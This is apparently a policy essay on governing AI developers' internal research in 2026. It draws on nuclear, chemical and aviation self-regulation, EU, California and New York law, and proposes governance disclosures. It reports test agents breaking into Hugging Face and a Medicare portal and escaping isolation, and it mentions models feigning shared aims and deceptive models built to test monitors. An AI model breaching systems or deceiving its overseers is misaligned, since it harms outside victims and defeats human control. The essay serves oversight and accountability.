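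Emissions were falling across the chemical industry, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look like a success. Readers could misinterpret AI developers' progress reports in the same way. If every company's tests and documents improve as the field matures, the improvement does not show that a voluntary commitment caused it.

In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study published the same year, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an industrial accident by more than two thirds.

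A plausible explanation is that a company suffers much of the harm from an accident, which can wreck its plant and injure its workers, while its pollution harms other people. If so, self-regulation can help companies do what is already in their interest but does little to protect outsiders. Theft of a model resembles an accident because the developer would lose its most valuable property, while a test that breaks into someone else's servers is more like pollution because the harm falls on others.

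### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The best example of successful self-regulation is American nuclear power. Months after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect and rate every plant. It then reveals the ratings to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. INPO does not make the ratings public, but the industry's insurer has used them to set premiums.

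*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but Rees had no uninspected reactors for comparison, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

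Rees's account of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure alone. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, repeatedly criticised the plant's management in the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on having a government regulator in the background with powers INPO lacked.

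The operators also had unusual reasons to cooperate. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so one company lost nothing by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown.

### Delegated certification at Boeing

Backing self-regulation with an outside regulator is not enough if the regulator learns too little. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

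The transportation committee of the House of Representatives published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020 after an 18-month investigation. It reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software later involved in both crashes activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

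This is uncomfortably similar to OpenAI's early warnings, where some staff also held information that never reached the people who needed it. But the committee investigated Boeing because two aircraft had crashed, so its report is limited evidence of how delegation works on average. American airlines had an excellent safety record for years under the same system. In 2019 the FAA's acting head estimated that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

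### Which conditions AI developers meet

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They looked at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record.

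This complicates the critics' case, because frequent inspection seems to have mattered more than threats, and a company pushed into a promise may do the minimum. But it also offers little support to defenders of private management, because the promises worked best where a regulator was already paying attention.

The table applies these findings to AI developers.

| What helped, or was missing | Evidence from older industries | AI developers in late 2026 |
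| --- | --- | --- |
| The company bears the cost of failure | Responsible Care appeared to reduce accidents but not pollution | Largely true if someone steals a model, much less so if a model harms strangers |
| Outsiders inspect the work itself | INPO's teams visit every nuclear plant | Assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms those companies agreed to |
| Competitors follow the same rules | Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO | Each developer writes its own framework, and some have none |
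| A regulator can act when peers fail | The government closed Peach Bottom | Powers are patchy, and many begin only at release |
| Staff can pass on bad news safely | Boeing employees did not tell the FAA about the simulator test | Two of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* have published a whistleblowing policy |

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest on inspection, where they made real progress in 2026. Developers are furthest from having common rules. They share some of the nuclear operators' fear of one another's accidents, since OpenAI's break-in led members of Congress to question Anthropic as well. But a developer also gains if a competitor has to stop, whereas an electricity company seldom gained when a neighbour's reactor shut down.

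Competition would make it hard to copy INPO. An engineer from Anthropic who inspected OpenAI's research would see secrets that her employer wants, so the inspectors would have to come from elsewhere. An independent body such as METR could supply some of them, if every leading developer agreed to admit it and to accept the same ratings. The inspectors could then tell a chief executive, in front of competitors, that the company's tests were badly run. But Peach Bottom's managers ignored that kind of criticism for years, until a regulator shut the plant.

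## Whether the law reaches research

The American nuclear regulator could shut the Peach Bottom plant because it had power over the plant's daily operation. AI regulators have much less power over research. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine the developers of the most powerful models, and a California law has required large developers to report on internal use since January. But the European law contains exemptions for research and testing, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover tests like the ones that went wrong in 2026.

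### Two exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI, including a commercial product, until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. According to Recital 25, both exemptions exist to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but kept both exemptions.

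The EU AI Act may apply to a model before its release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* puts research, development and prototyping before release outside the Act, which can be read as exempting every unreleased model. But under Article 3(11), a developer also puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use" in the EU. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that this can include use by the developer's own staff. If so, the exemption ends when employees start using a model, which may be months before any customer sees it.

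The Act treats models and systems differently, which makes this harder to settle. A model is what training produces, while a system adds the software, tools and permissions that let the model do things. The Act applies to a system once a developer puts it into service. It applies to a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, only once the developer places it on the market. A developer could therefore say that its in-house model has never been placed on the market.

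Under Recital 97, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An in-house coding agent is a model with tools attached, so it would qualify. However, the recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes most of a developer's code is probably essential to its products, but it is harder to call an experiment essential when the developer may abandon it.

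Pistillo also points out that, under the opposite reading, the Act might cover a company's in-house use of a system built on a weak, specialised model but not its in-house use of the most powerful general-purpose one. This is a good argument about what lawmakers should have wanted. It is less certain that a court would accept it, because recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo calls the question open. Kwon and Casper favour Pistillo's reading, but they cite Pistillo for it, so they add little independent support.

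The science exemption raises a separate problem because the Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, based on the scale of the work and whether its purpose is to develop a product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's analysis, gives examples of AI that might pass, including a model that researchers deliberately made deceptive to study it and one that simulates how a fruit fly walks. A method for getting more work out of a developer's chips would fail because it helps to build the next product.

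Both halves of the test are hard to apply. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is enormous, citing the Large Hadron Collider. A general discovery about how models learn may also soon end up in a product. Still, the word "sole" in Article 2(6) narrows the exemption, because a model that a company uses for both science and product development does not qualify.

| Work | If "put into service" means release to others | If it includes use by staff |
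| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff use an unreleased model to write the company's code | Exempt until release | Covered |
| Researchers build a deceptive model only to study deception | Exempt | Exempt |
| A team tests whether a new prototype can hack, and nobody uses it for anything else | Exempt | Probably still exempt |
| A team runs the same test on a model already on sale, with safeguards off | The developer already has duties for the model, but may argue that the test version is separate | The same |

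The broader reading matters most for everyday internal use and least for hacking tests, which caused most of the known harm in 2026. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing that comes before any use, internal or external. An internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, so the exemption might not apply if OpenAI's staff had already been using the prototype for other work.

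Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. Applying it to a model that escapes to a stranger's server would be a stretch, even though the model has left the laboratory.

### The European inquiry

The European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins on 31 July, two days before it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September it had sent its first requests for information to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation.

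Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

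In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation.

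Several lawyers think the research exemption puts the tests out of the Commission's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then be judging how a developer manages risk, not regulating the experiment itself. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission includes loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. Under its guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run". A developer that sells a model may therefore have to answer for what happened while it was training and testing that model.

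This argument is fairly strong for a model that later goes on sale, but weaker for a prototype that the company never releases. The Commission would have to show that the prototype was an early version of a released model, or that the break-in exposed a fault in how the developer manages the risks of models it does sell. OpenAI's failure to switch on its monitoring for the hacking tests might be such a fault.

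Even if the exemption protects the tests, the inquiry has already obliged both companies to explain themselves to a public body. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin explained in The Next Web that a company can be fined solely for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, adds procedures for accessing models, appointing independent experts and hearing a company's reply before fining it. This process meets Bovens's definition of accountability, unlike the letters that members of Congress sent to the same companies in August.

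A court could still decide that the Commission has no authority to punish anyone for a research accident. Political pressure could also discourage a fine, since President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July. The Commission learned of these incidents because the companies and Hugging Face announced them, and it has not yet uncovered an undisclosed research accident using its new powers.

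### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, explicitly mentions internal use. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries of those assessments. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly identical provisions and a starting date of January 2027.

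| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries on internal use | Every quarter, in confidence | Every quarter, in confidence |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, with renewal every two years |
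| Staff who raise concerns | Legal protection for staff who handle serious risks, and an anonymous channel inside the company | No equivalent provision |

These laws avoid much of the European argument over whether internal use counts. But some duties begin only when a developer decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. A model that runs experiments day and night for 20 researchers is much more dangerous than one that 5,000 office workers occasionally use to tidy an email, even though it has far fewer users. Each developer can choose the interpretation that suits it until a regulator or court settles the matter.

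The hacking test described earlier could fall outside this duty, since a week on isolated machines is hardly extensive use. The developer would still have to cover internal use in its framework and might have to report an escape.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If both laws had been in force and had covered the breach, the deadline for reporting it would have been 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. Both laws would have required reports to American officials, but not to Australia. California defines critical safety incidents mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that exposes some unpublished statistics could easily fall outside its definition.

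### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York laws with a bill in Congress and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. First, the scope is unclear in terms such as "own use" in the EU law and "extensively" in the two state laws. Second, the rules assess a model at particular moments, although a company may change it every day. Third, regulators cannot see which models exist inside a company, so they don't know what to ask about.

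To illustrate the second gap, suppose a developer assesses an internal model at the start of January and finds that it succeeds in 20% of practice break-ins. Engineers then improve it every working day, with new tools or further training on the company's code. Each change adds half a percentage point to its success rate. The company's framework calls for a new disclosure only if a single change adds five points or more.

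| Date | Changes since the assessment | Success rate | New disclosure under the company's rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of January | 0 | 20% | Already assessed |
| Mid-January | 10 | 25% | No |
| Mid-February | 30 | 35% | No |
| End of March | 60 | 50% | No, but the quarterly summary is due |

The model has become two and a half times as successful at breaking into computers, and the developer has followed its own rule throughout. California and New York require developers to say how they decide that a change is big enough to disclose, but let them choose the criteria. In this example, the developer could fix the problem by comparing each version with the one it last assessed, which would require a new disclosure after ten changes. It would also need to test the model often enough to notice the increase.

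More frequent summaries would be of limited help. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days after the company's hacking tests restarted, so even a monthly summary could have arrived weeks too late. The summaries in both states also leave out the underlying test data, so officials cannot independently check them.

The EU's code of practice handles change somewhat better. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The code calls for developers to reassess a model's risks when they give it new tools or more computing power to work with. But the developer still judges whether a change is material, and it could call each of the 60 changes trivial. The most detailed reports are also due when a developer places a model on the market, so for a model that stays in-house, the Commission may get little more than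 a general description of the company's procedures unless a serious incident occurs.

The third gap is partly circular. A regulator usually needs to know that a company falls under a law before it can demand information, but it may need that information to establish that the company is covered. New York's registration requirement solves half of this. Officials will have a list of developers, including any that never release a product, but the list will not show which models each company has or what those models can do. People inside the company who notice a problem therefore matter a great deal, and the New York law's failure to protect them is a weakness.

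### Federal bills and the White House accord

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, would give the government wide powers over research that would be hard to use. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than either state receives. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company that kept a powerful model in-house for years could ignore the bill, and officials would probably find out only from a whistleblower or an accident.

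Two more recent proposals, described earlier, focus on what a model does rather than when its developer releases it. The bill that would let Homeland Security intervene could cover a break-in during a test, though officials would first have to learn of it. The Stop Rogue AI Act's tamper-proof logs could help them reconstruct what happened. Neither proposal would give a regulator a list of dangerous experiments in advance.

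The Trump administration has relied on a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, after the companies are supposed to have hired the auditors.

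The accord could reach research more directly than a law about product releases, because auditors of a company's internal controls can ask who approves a hacking test and whether the monitors are on. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them may suffer only embarrassment. When the audits start will matter less than whether the auditors answer to anyone besides the company that hires them.

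### For and against exempting research

Without an exemption, a doctoral student might need a lawyer before training a small model. Universities rarely have compliance departments like those of large developers, and rules written for commercial products would fit many of their experiments badly. For example, a model built only to test an idea has no intended users to describe. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight, acknowledge that a badly written rule could discourage useful experiments.

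Some research that looks dangerous also protects the public. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) explains that the European exemptions let universities and security companies build attacking agents so that defenders can prepare for them. Criminals don't apply for permission, so a law that delayed this work would not delay them. The same reasoning applies to the deliberately deceptive models that safety researchers build to test monitors.

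But the paper also criticizes the exemption for leaving the practice unregulated and hard to regulate afterwards. The exemption depends on the work's stage or purpose, regardless of how dangerous it is. Researchers may remove a model's safeguards for the tests that Article 2(8) exempts, and the newest models go through those tests before anybody knows what they can do. At least on the narrower reading of "put into service", a company can also lengthen the exempt period by keeping a model in-house, which gives developers a reason to do more of their riskiest work where outsiders cannot see it.

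Under Recital 25, exempt research should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law. This would have a large effect on a medical trial, because ethics committees and professional bodies already apply such standards, but AI research has few equivalent bodies.

Defenders of the exemption argue most convincingly against requiring approvals and paperwork for ordinary experiments. They have a much weaker case for exempting a developer from telling people that its model has broken into their computers, because telling them doesn't delay research.

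### Where to draw the line

A legislature that wanted to protect ordinary science and still cover dangerous work could base the law's boundary on the purpose of the research, the model's abilities, the computing power behind it or the danger to outsiders. The table applies each criterion to four projects discussed earlier, on the assumption that the last three use a developer's most powerful models.

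| Boundary | Student's model for reading shipping records | Model built to hide faults and test monitors | Hacking tests before the Hugging Face break-in | Agent that entered the Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose: exempt pure science | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Unclear |
| Capability: cover models that can do serious harm | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Computing power: cover models above a fixed amount | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |
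| Exposure: cover work that could reach outsiders | Exempt | Covered if the rule allows for failed isolation | Covered if the rule allows for failed isolation | Covered |

A boundary based on purpose protects science well but is a poor way to identify dangerous research. OpenAI learned from the hacking tests what its models could do, which is a scientific question, and also which safeguards its products needed. A company could describe such tests as science or as product development, but the description would not have changed the risk to Hugging Face's servers.

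Capability is closer to what matters, since a model that cannot hack is unlikely to break into anything. But somebody has to test a new model before anyone knows what it can do, and that first test may itself be dangerous. A rule could address this by presuming that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's previous best until tests show otherwise.

Computing power is easier to check. California's law uses it, together with revenue, to decide which developers are large enough to regulate, and sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training a model. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in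 two, so developers could soon build equally dangerous models well below the threshold. Kwon and Casper suggest also counting the computing power a company uses to run a model, which would limit how long the company could use a model heavily before the rules applied.

Exposure follows most directly from the definition of research risk, and it is the only one of the four that would treat the same model differently on an isolated machine and on the open internet. But developers can be wrong about what a model can reach. Anthropic believed its contractor's machines were offline, so a rule that exempted isolated tests would have wrongly exempted Anthropic's. Such a rule would have to require someone to check the connection and ask what the model could do if the isolation failed.

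The best arrangement would probably use different boundaries for different duties. Computing power is a good enough test of who must register, because a company that registers unnecessarily loses only a little time. Capability and exposure together are a better test of which experiments need precautions or a report to a regulator. The duty to notify victims should have no exemption for research. The student would have no duty to the state for reading her shipping records, but both she and OpenAI would have to tell a server's owner about a break-in, even if they considered it research.

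## What transparency about governance requires

Transparency about governance mainly requires developers to disclose who decided to run a model, under which rule, on what evidence, and who could have stopped it. Even a regulator with full power over research would have to find out how a developer made its decisions. Readers seldom learn these facts, because developers publish much more about their models than about their decisions. A model card, for example, can cover how well a model did in tests, where it tends to fail and which safeguards are in place.

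### Why a model card does not reveal a decision

Suppose two developers each announce that a new model succeeds in 50% of practice break-ins. The first had decided in advance that staff could use any model scoring below 60%, and its risk officer approved this one. The second had set the limit at 40% in advance, but an executive let staff use the model over the risk officer's objection. Their model cards could be identical, so anyone deciding which company to trust with a more dangerous model would need to know about the limit, the objection and the override. They would also need the score, because a record of approvals is hard to judge without knowing what the model can do.

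OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in had the same gap, since it did not reveal who had approved restarting the tests.

Public scorecards mostly measure how open companies are about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers publish each year, covers 15 areas such as training data, access to the model and monitoring after release. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023, but by 2025 they were last and second-to-last of the six companies scored every year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) calls transparency about companies' practices "an essential public good". But a company could regain much of its standing by describing its data and models, without telling outsiders who approves a dangerous test.

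California's SB 53 gets closer. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices used to put it into effect. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. But the law does not require the developer to disclose who applied the framework to those results, or whether anybody disagreed.

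### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues presented their disclosure framework at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covers any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it. This boundary is sensible because a model that can alter the next model's training is just as worrying after its release.

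| Category | Examples of what to disclose | What outsiders gain | Main costs | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their scores on tests of AI research; their share of the computing power used to run models | An early sign of danger and of faster AI research | Reveals strategy and may make competitors speed up; frequent testing is laborious | Publish summaries, or publish after a short delay |
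| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work unsupervised; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | An idea of how far an error or sabotage could spread | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Describe tasks in general terms and give trusted outsiders the rest |
| Safety measures | Which monitors exist; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Evidence that the safeguards work, and a chance for experts to find faults | Could help attackers; could embarrass the company | Publish an edited account and send details through secure channels |
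| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report problems; how the company revises its rules | Assurance that rules exist, and a view of who controls powerful models | Could embarrass the company, discourage it from examining itself, or let it excuse weak rules by pointing to weaker ones elsewhere | Publish summaries and keep detailed reviews confidential |

Disclosing governance mostly carries different risks from disclosing safety measures. Describing a monitor might help someone evade it, while describing an approval process mainly exposes the company to criticism. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, but a more serious danger is that a company will stop looking for faults it would have to publish.

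Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities for developers that will not disclose everything: which worrying behaviour the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models differ from public ones, which safeguards protect them, and how much of the training process human experts review. These are useful, but a company could disclose all four without revealing who approves internal use or who can overrule the risk staff. Even the longer governance list mainly covers standing rules, which a company could describe accurately a week after an executive had set them aside.

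Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because someone could later use a false written statement against them. That risk should deter outright lies, but it does less to prevent statements that are accurate yet incomplete, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

### The standard for a risk report

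Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide to the reports that developers make about internal use. They want a developer to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the use is acceptably safe. The case should consider two sources of danger, the model itself and a malicious employee, and ask three things about each:

- **Means:** could the model or the employee cause serious harm, and do it covertly?
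- **Motive:** is either of them inclined to?
- **Opportunity:** would permissions, monitors and other safeguards give either the chance?

Time affects the three kinds of argument differently. The argument that a model isn't capable enough gets weaker with each new model. The argument that it couldn't get out is strongest when somebody regularly tries to prove it wrong. Anthropic's belief that its contractor's test machines were offline was an argument of this kind, and nobody had checked it adequately. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, although motive is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

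The guide also sets out when to report on a system that is riskier than anything the developer has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If the system undermines the previous safety case, the developer should send the regulator a new or amended one within 14 days. Otherwise a quarterly report is enough, and it can be short if little has changed. The quarterly report is partly meant to catch many small changes that add up to a large one.

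A model with reduced safeguards used in a week-long hacking test could easily meet these conditions, yet the test might end a week before the report was due. A risk report can therefore help a regulator judge a developer's habits, but it cannot replace a person with the power to stop the test.

Some of the guide's standards are especially useful for checking a developer's decisions. The developer should present the best arguments against its own conclusion, state how uncertain it is, and explain why it has left out any recommended evidence, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. It should also report how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards, who reads the monitors' output, and what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitors catch.

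Delaney and colleagues warn that "reporting alone is not sufficient", since the value of the reports depends on the regulator's ability to assess them. A safety case is also an argument for a decision, so a reader who wants to judge how the company reached that decision needs a record of events, including those that are awkward for the company.

### Eight things to record

A developer should publish which offices can approve, stop and restart hazardous work, and how often senior staff overruled the advisers. Leaders who overrule advisers in one of 200 decisions are keeping that power for exceptional cases, but if they do so in 40, the advisers have little influence. The count should include cases in which an executive blocked work the advisers had approved, because those decisions can also be arbitrary.

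The company should write down in advance what result or condition would lead it to refuse approval, because someone who sets the limit after seeing the score can always choose one that the model passes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed recording objections before anyone acts on a decision. The objector should write the entry, because the manager who won the argument may summarise the objection unfairly. If only three people advised on a test, readers may work out who wrote even an anonymous objection, so a company may need to publish quarterly totals and keep the individual entries private.

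Every exception to a rule needs a reason, an owner and an end date. Exceptions that nobody requested are the hardest to find, but a simple comparison of two lists can reveal them. If a developer's computers log 400 hacking tests in a year and its files contain only 388 approvals, the company has to explain the other 12 tests.

**Incidents and near misses.** A near miss is a failure that could have harmed someone but did not, such as a model reaching a forbidden server and stopping there. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for logging strange behaviour by models, so that staff don't lose warning signs while debating whether they count. Incident reports need to give the number of tests as well as the total. For example, the six bad runs Anthropic found in July were about four in every 100,000.

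SB 53 already requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the developer judges which changes are material, it should also publish the old and new wording side by side, so that readers can see changes such as "will" becoming "may".

**Conflicts of interest.** The record should show whether anyone who took part in a decision stood to gain from it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, is a good model. Its notes disclose that, since working on the report, one contributor has joined the state office that will receive developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Readers are entitled to know about these moves, even though they do not discredit the report.

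After an accident, companies promise improvements, and public attention moves on. The company should publish a list of its promises, giving each one an owner, a due date and a test of whether the repair works. It should keep the list public until every item is finished, and mark any that are late. Delaney and colleagues argue that if a safeguard looked adequate on paper and failed, readers should also trust the company's other written assurances less.

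### Who should see what

Much of this information could go to regulators or assessors and never reach the public. Partnership on AI (2026), in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors". The report assesses how well 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, publicly document the effects of their models. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote it, drew on more than 150 documents and split four practices into 19 activities, according to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*.

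The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, and moderate progress in supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing feedback from users. The rest of the field did worst on incidents, with limited progress. (Its progress on usage is rated "limited" in one of the report's two summary tables and "moderate" in the other.) The public knows more than ever about what people do with AI and how it might affect jobs, but Partnership on AI concludes that outsiders cannot tell how common serious incidents and other harms are.

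Pratt and Tanjaya examined public documents about the effects of models after release, so their ratings cannot show how much companies now tell regulators privately, or whether private reports have replaced public ones. They did not study internal use, but their warning about closed doors describes what has happened to internal use in California.

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". The report favoured "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The law follows this advice for safety frameworks and reports on released models. But it exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and the confidential summaries about internal use from public-records requests.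 From January 2027 the state must publish yearly reports on incidents, but these will combine the details and remove the companies' identities, so citizens will not know which developer to ask about an incident.

Confidential reports can still support accountability if the officials who read them can check their accuracy. Singer and colleagues say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that the "verify" half of the policy is unfinished.

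The table divides the eight items among four audiences. The regulator should get serious cases automatically and have the right to request the rest. Assessors should be able to read everything, but only on the company's premises, because a government archive of every developer's logs would attract thieves.

| Item | Public | Regulator and outside assessor | Staff | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
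| Decision rights and overrides | Which offices hold each power; number of overrides per quarter | Every override, with reasons | Names and phone numbers of people who can stop a test | See who can actually start a run on the company's computers |
| Criteria | The conditions in general terms | Exact limits and the evidence for meeting them | The full criteria | Confirm that the criteria are older than the results |
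| Dissent | Number of objections and their gist | The full text | Objectors can read and correct their own entries | Interview objectors privately |
| Exceptions | Number and type | Each one, with its owner and end date | Any that affect their work | Match the log of tests against the approvals |
| Incidents and near misses | Totals, number of tests, and an account of each serious case | Timelines and logs | Lessons from each case, without blame | Search a sample of logs; send a harmless practice alert and see whether staff record it |
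| Policy changes | Old and new wording, with the reason | Drafts and internal advice | Notice before the change takes effect | Compare with archived copies |
| Conflicts of interest | The kind of interest, and whether the person took part | Amounts | Declarations by people who supervise their work | Inspect pay and share records |
| Promised repairs | The promise, due date and current state | Test results | Who is responsible for each repair | Repeat the test that failed |

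Companies often forget that their governance documents are also for their own staff. An engineer who sees an alert at night needs to know who can stop the test, and a document that only directors and regulators have read will not help her.

### One decision, two records

Suppose a developer runs the week-long hacking test discussed earlier. It publishes one page about the decision 60 days after the test and keeps a fuller record for its board, its assessor and the regulator.

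| Entry | One-page public record | Confidential record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Run a seven-day hacking test on an unreleased model with some safeguards off | The exact version, the safeguards removed, the practice targets and a diagram of the network |
| Who decided | The chief scientific officer; the chief risk officer or any on-call security engineer could have stopped the test | Names, and the time of each approval |
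| Rule | The machines must be offline, a monitor must be running, and a weaker model must be unable to answer the question | The evidence for each condition, who checked it and when |
| Advice | Two advisers favoured approval; one wanted to try a weaker model first; the officer thought earlier tests had settled that point | The objection in the adviser's own words, and the officer's reply |
| Exceptions | One: on two nights a single person watched the monitor, instead of the usual two | Who allowed this, why, and when the permission ended |
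| Conflicts | Part of the officer's bonus depends on the model's release date | The amount, and advice on whether someone else should have decided |
| Events | Three serious alerts; staff paused the test each time; one alert revealed a connection to another of the developer's own servers; the model reached no outside system | Full logs; the pauses came 4, 9 and 21 minutes after the alerts, and the company's limit is 15 |
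| Repairs | Block such connections: done, and an assessor repeated the check. Hire another night watcher: three weeks late | Test results, the people responsible and the cause of the delay |
| Withheld | The network diagram and results on two tasks, to protect cybersecurity; an assessor agreed; next review in six months | The withheld material and the assessor's comments |

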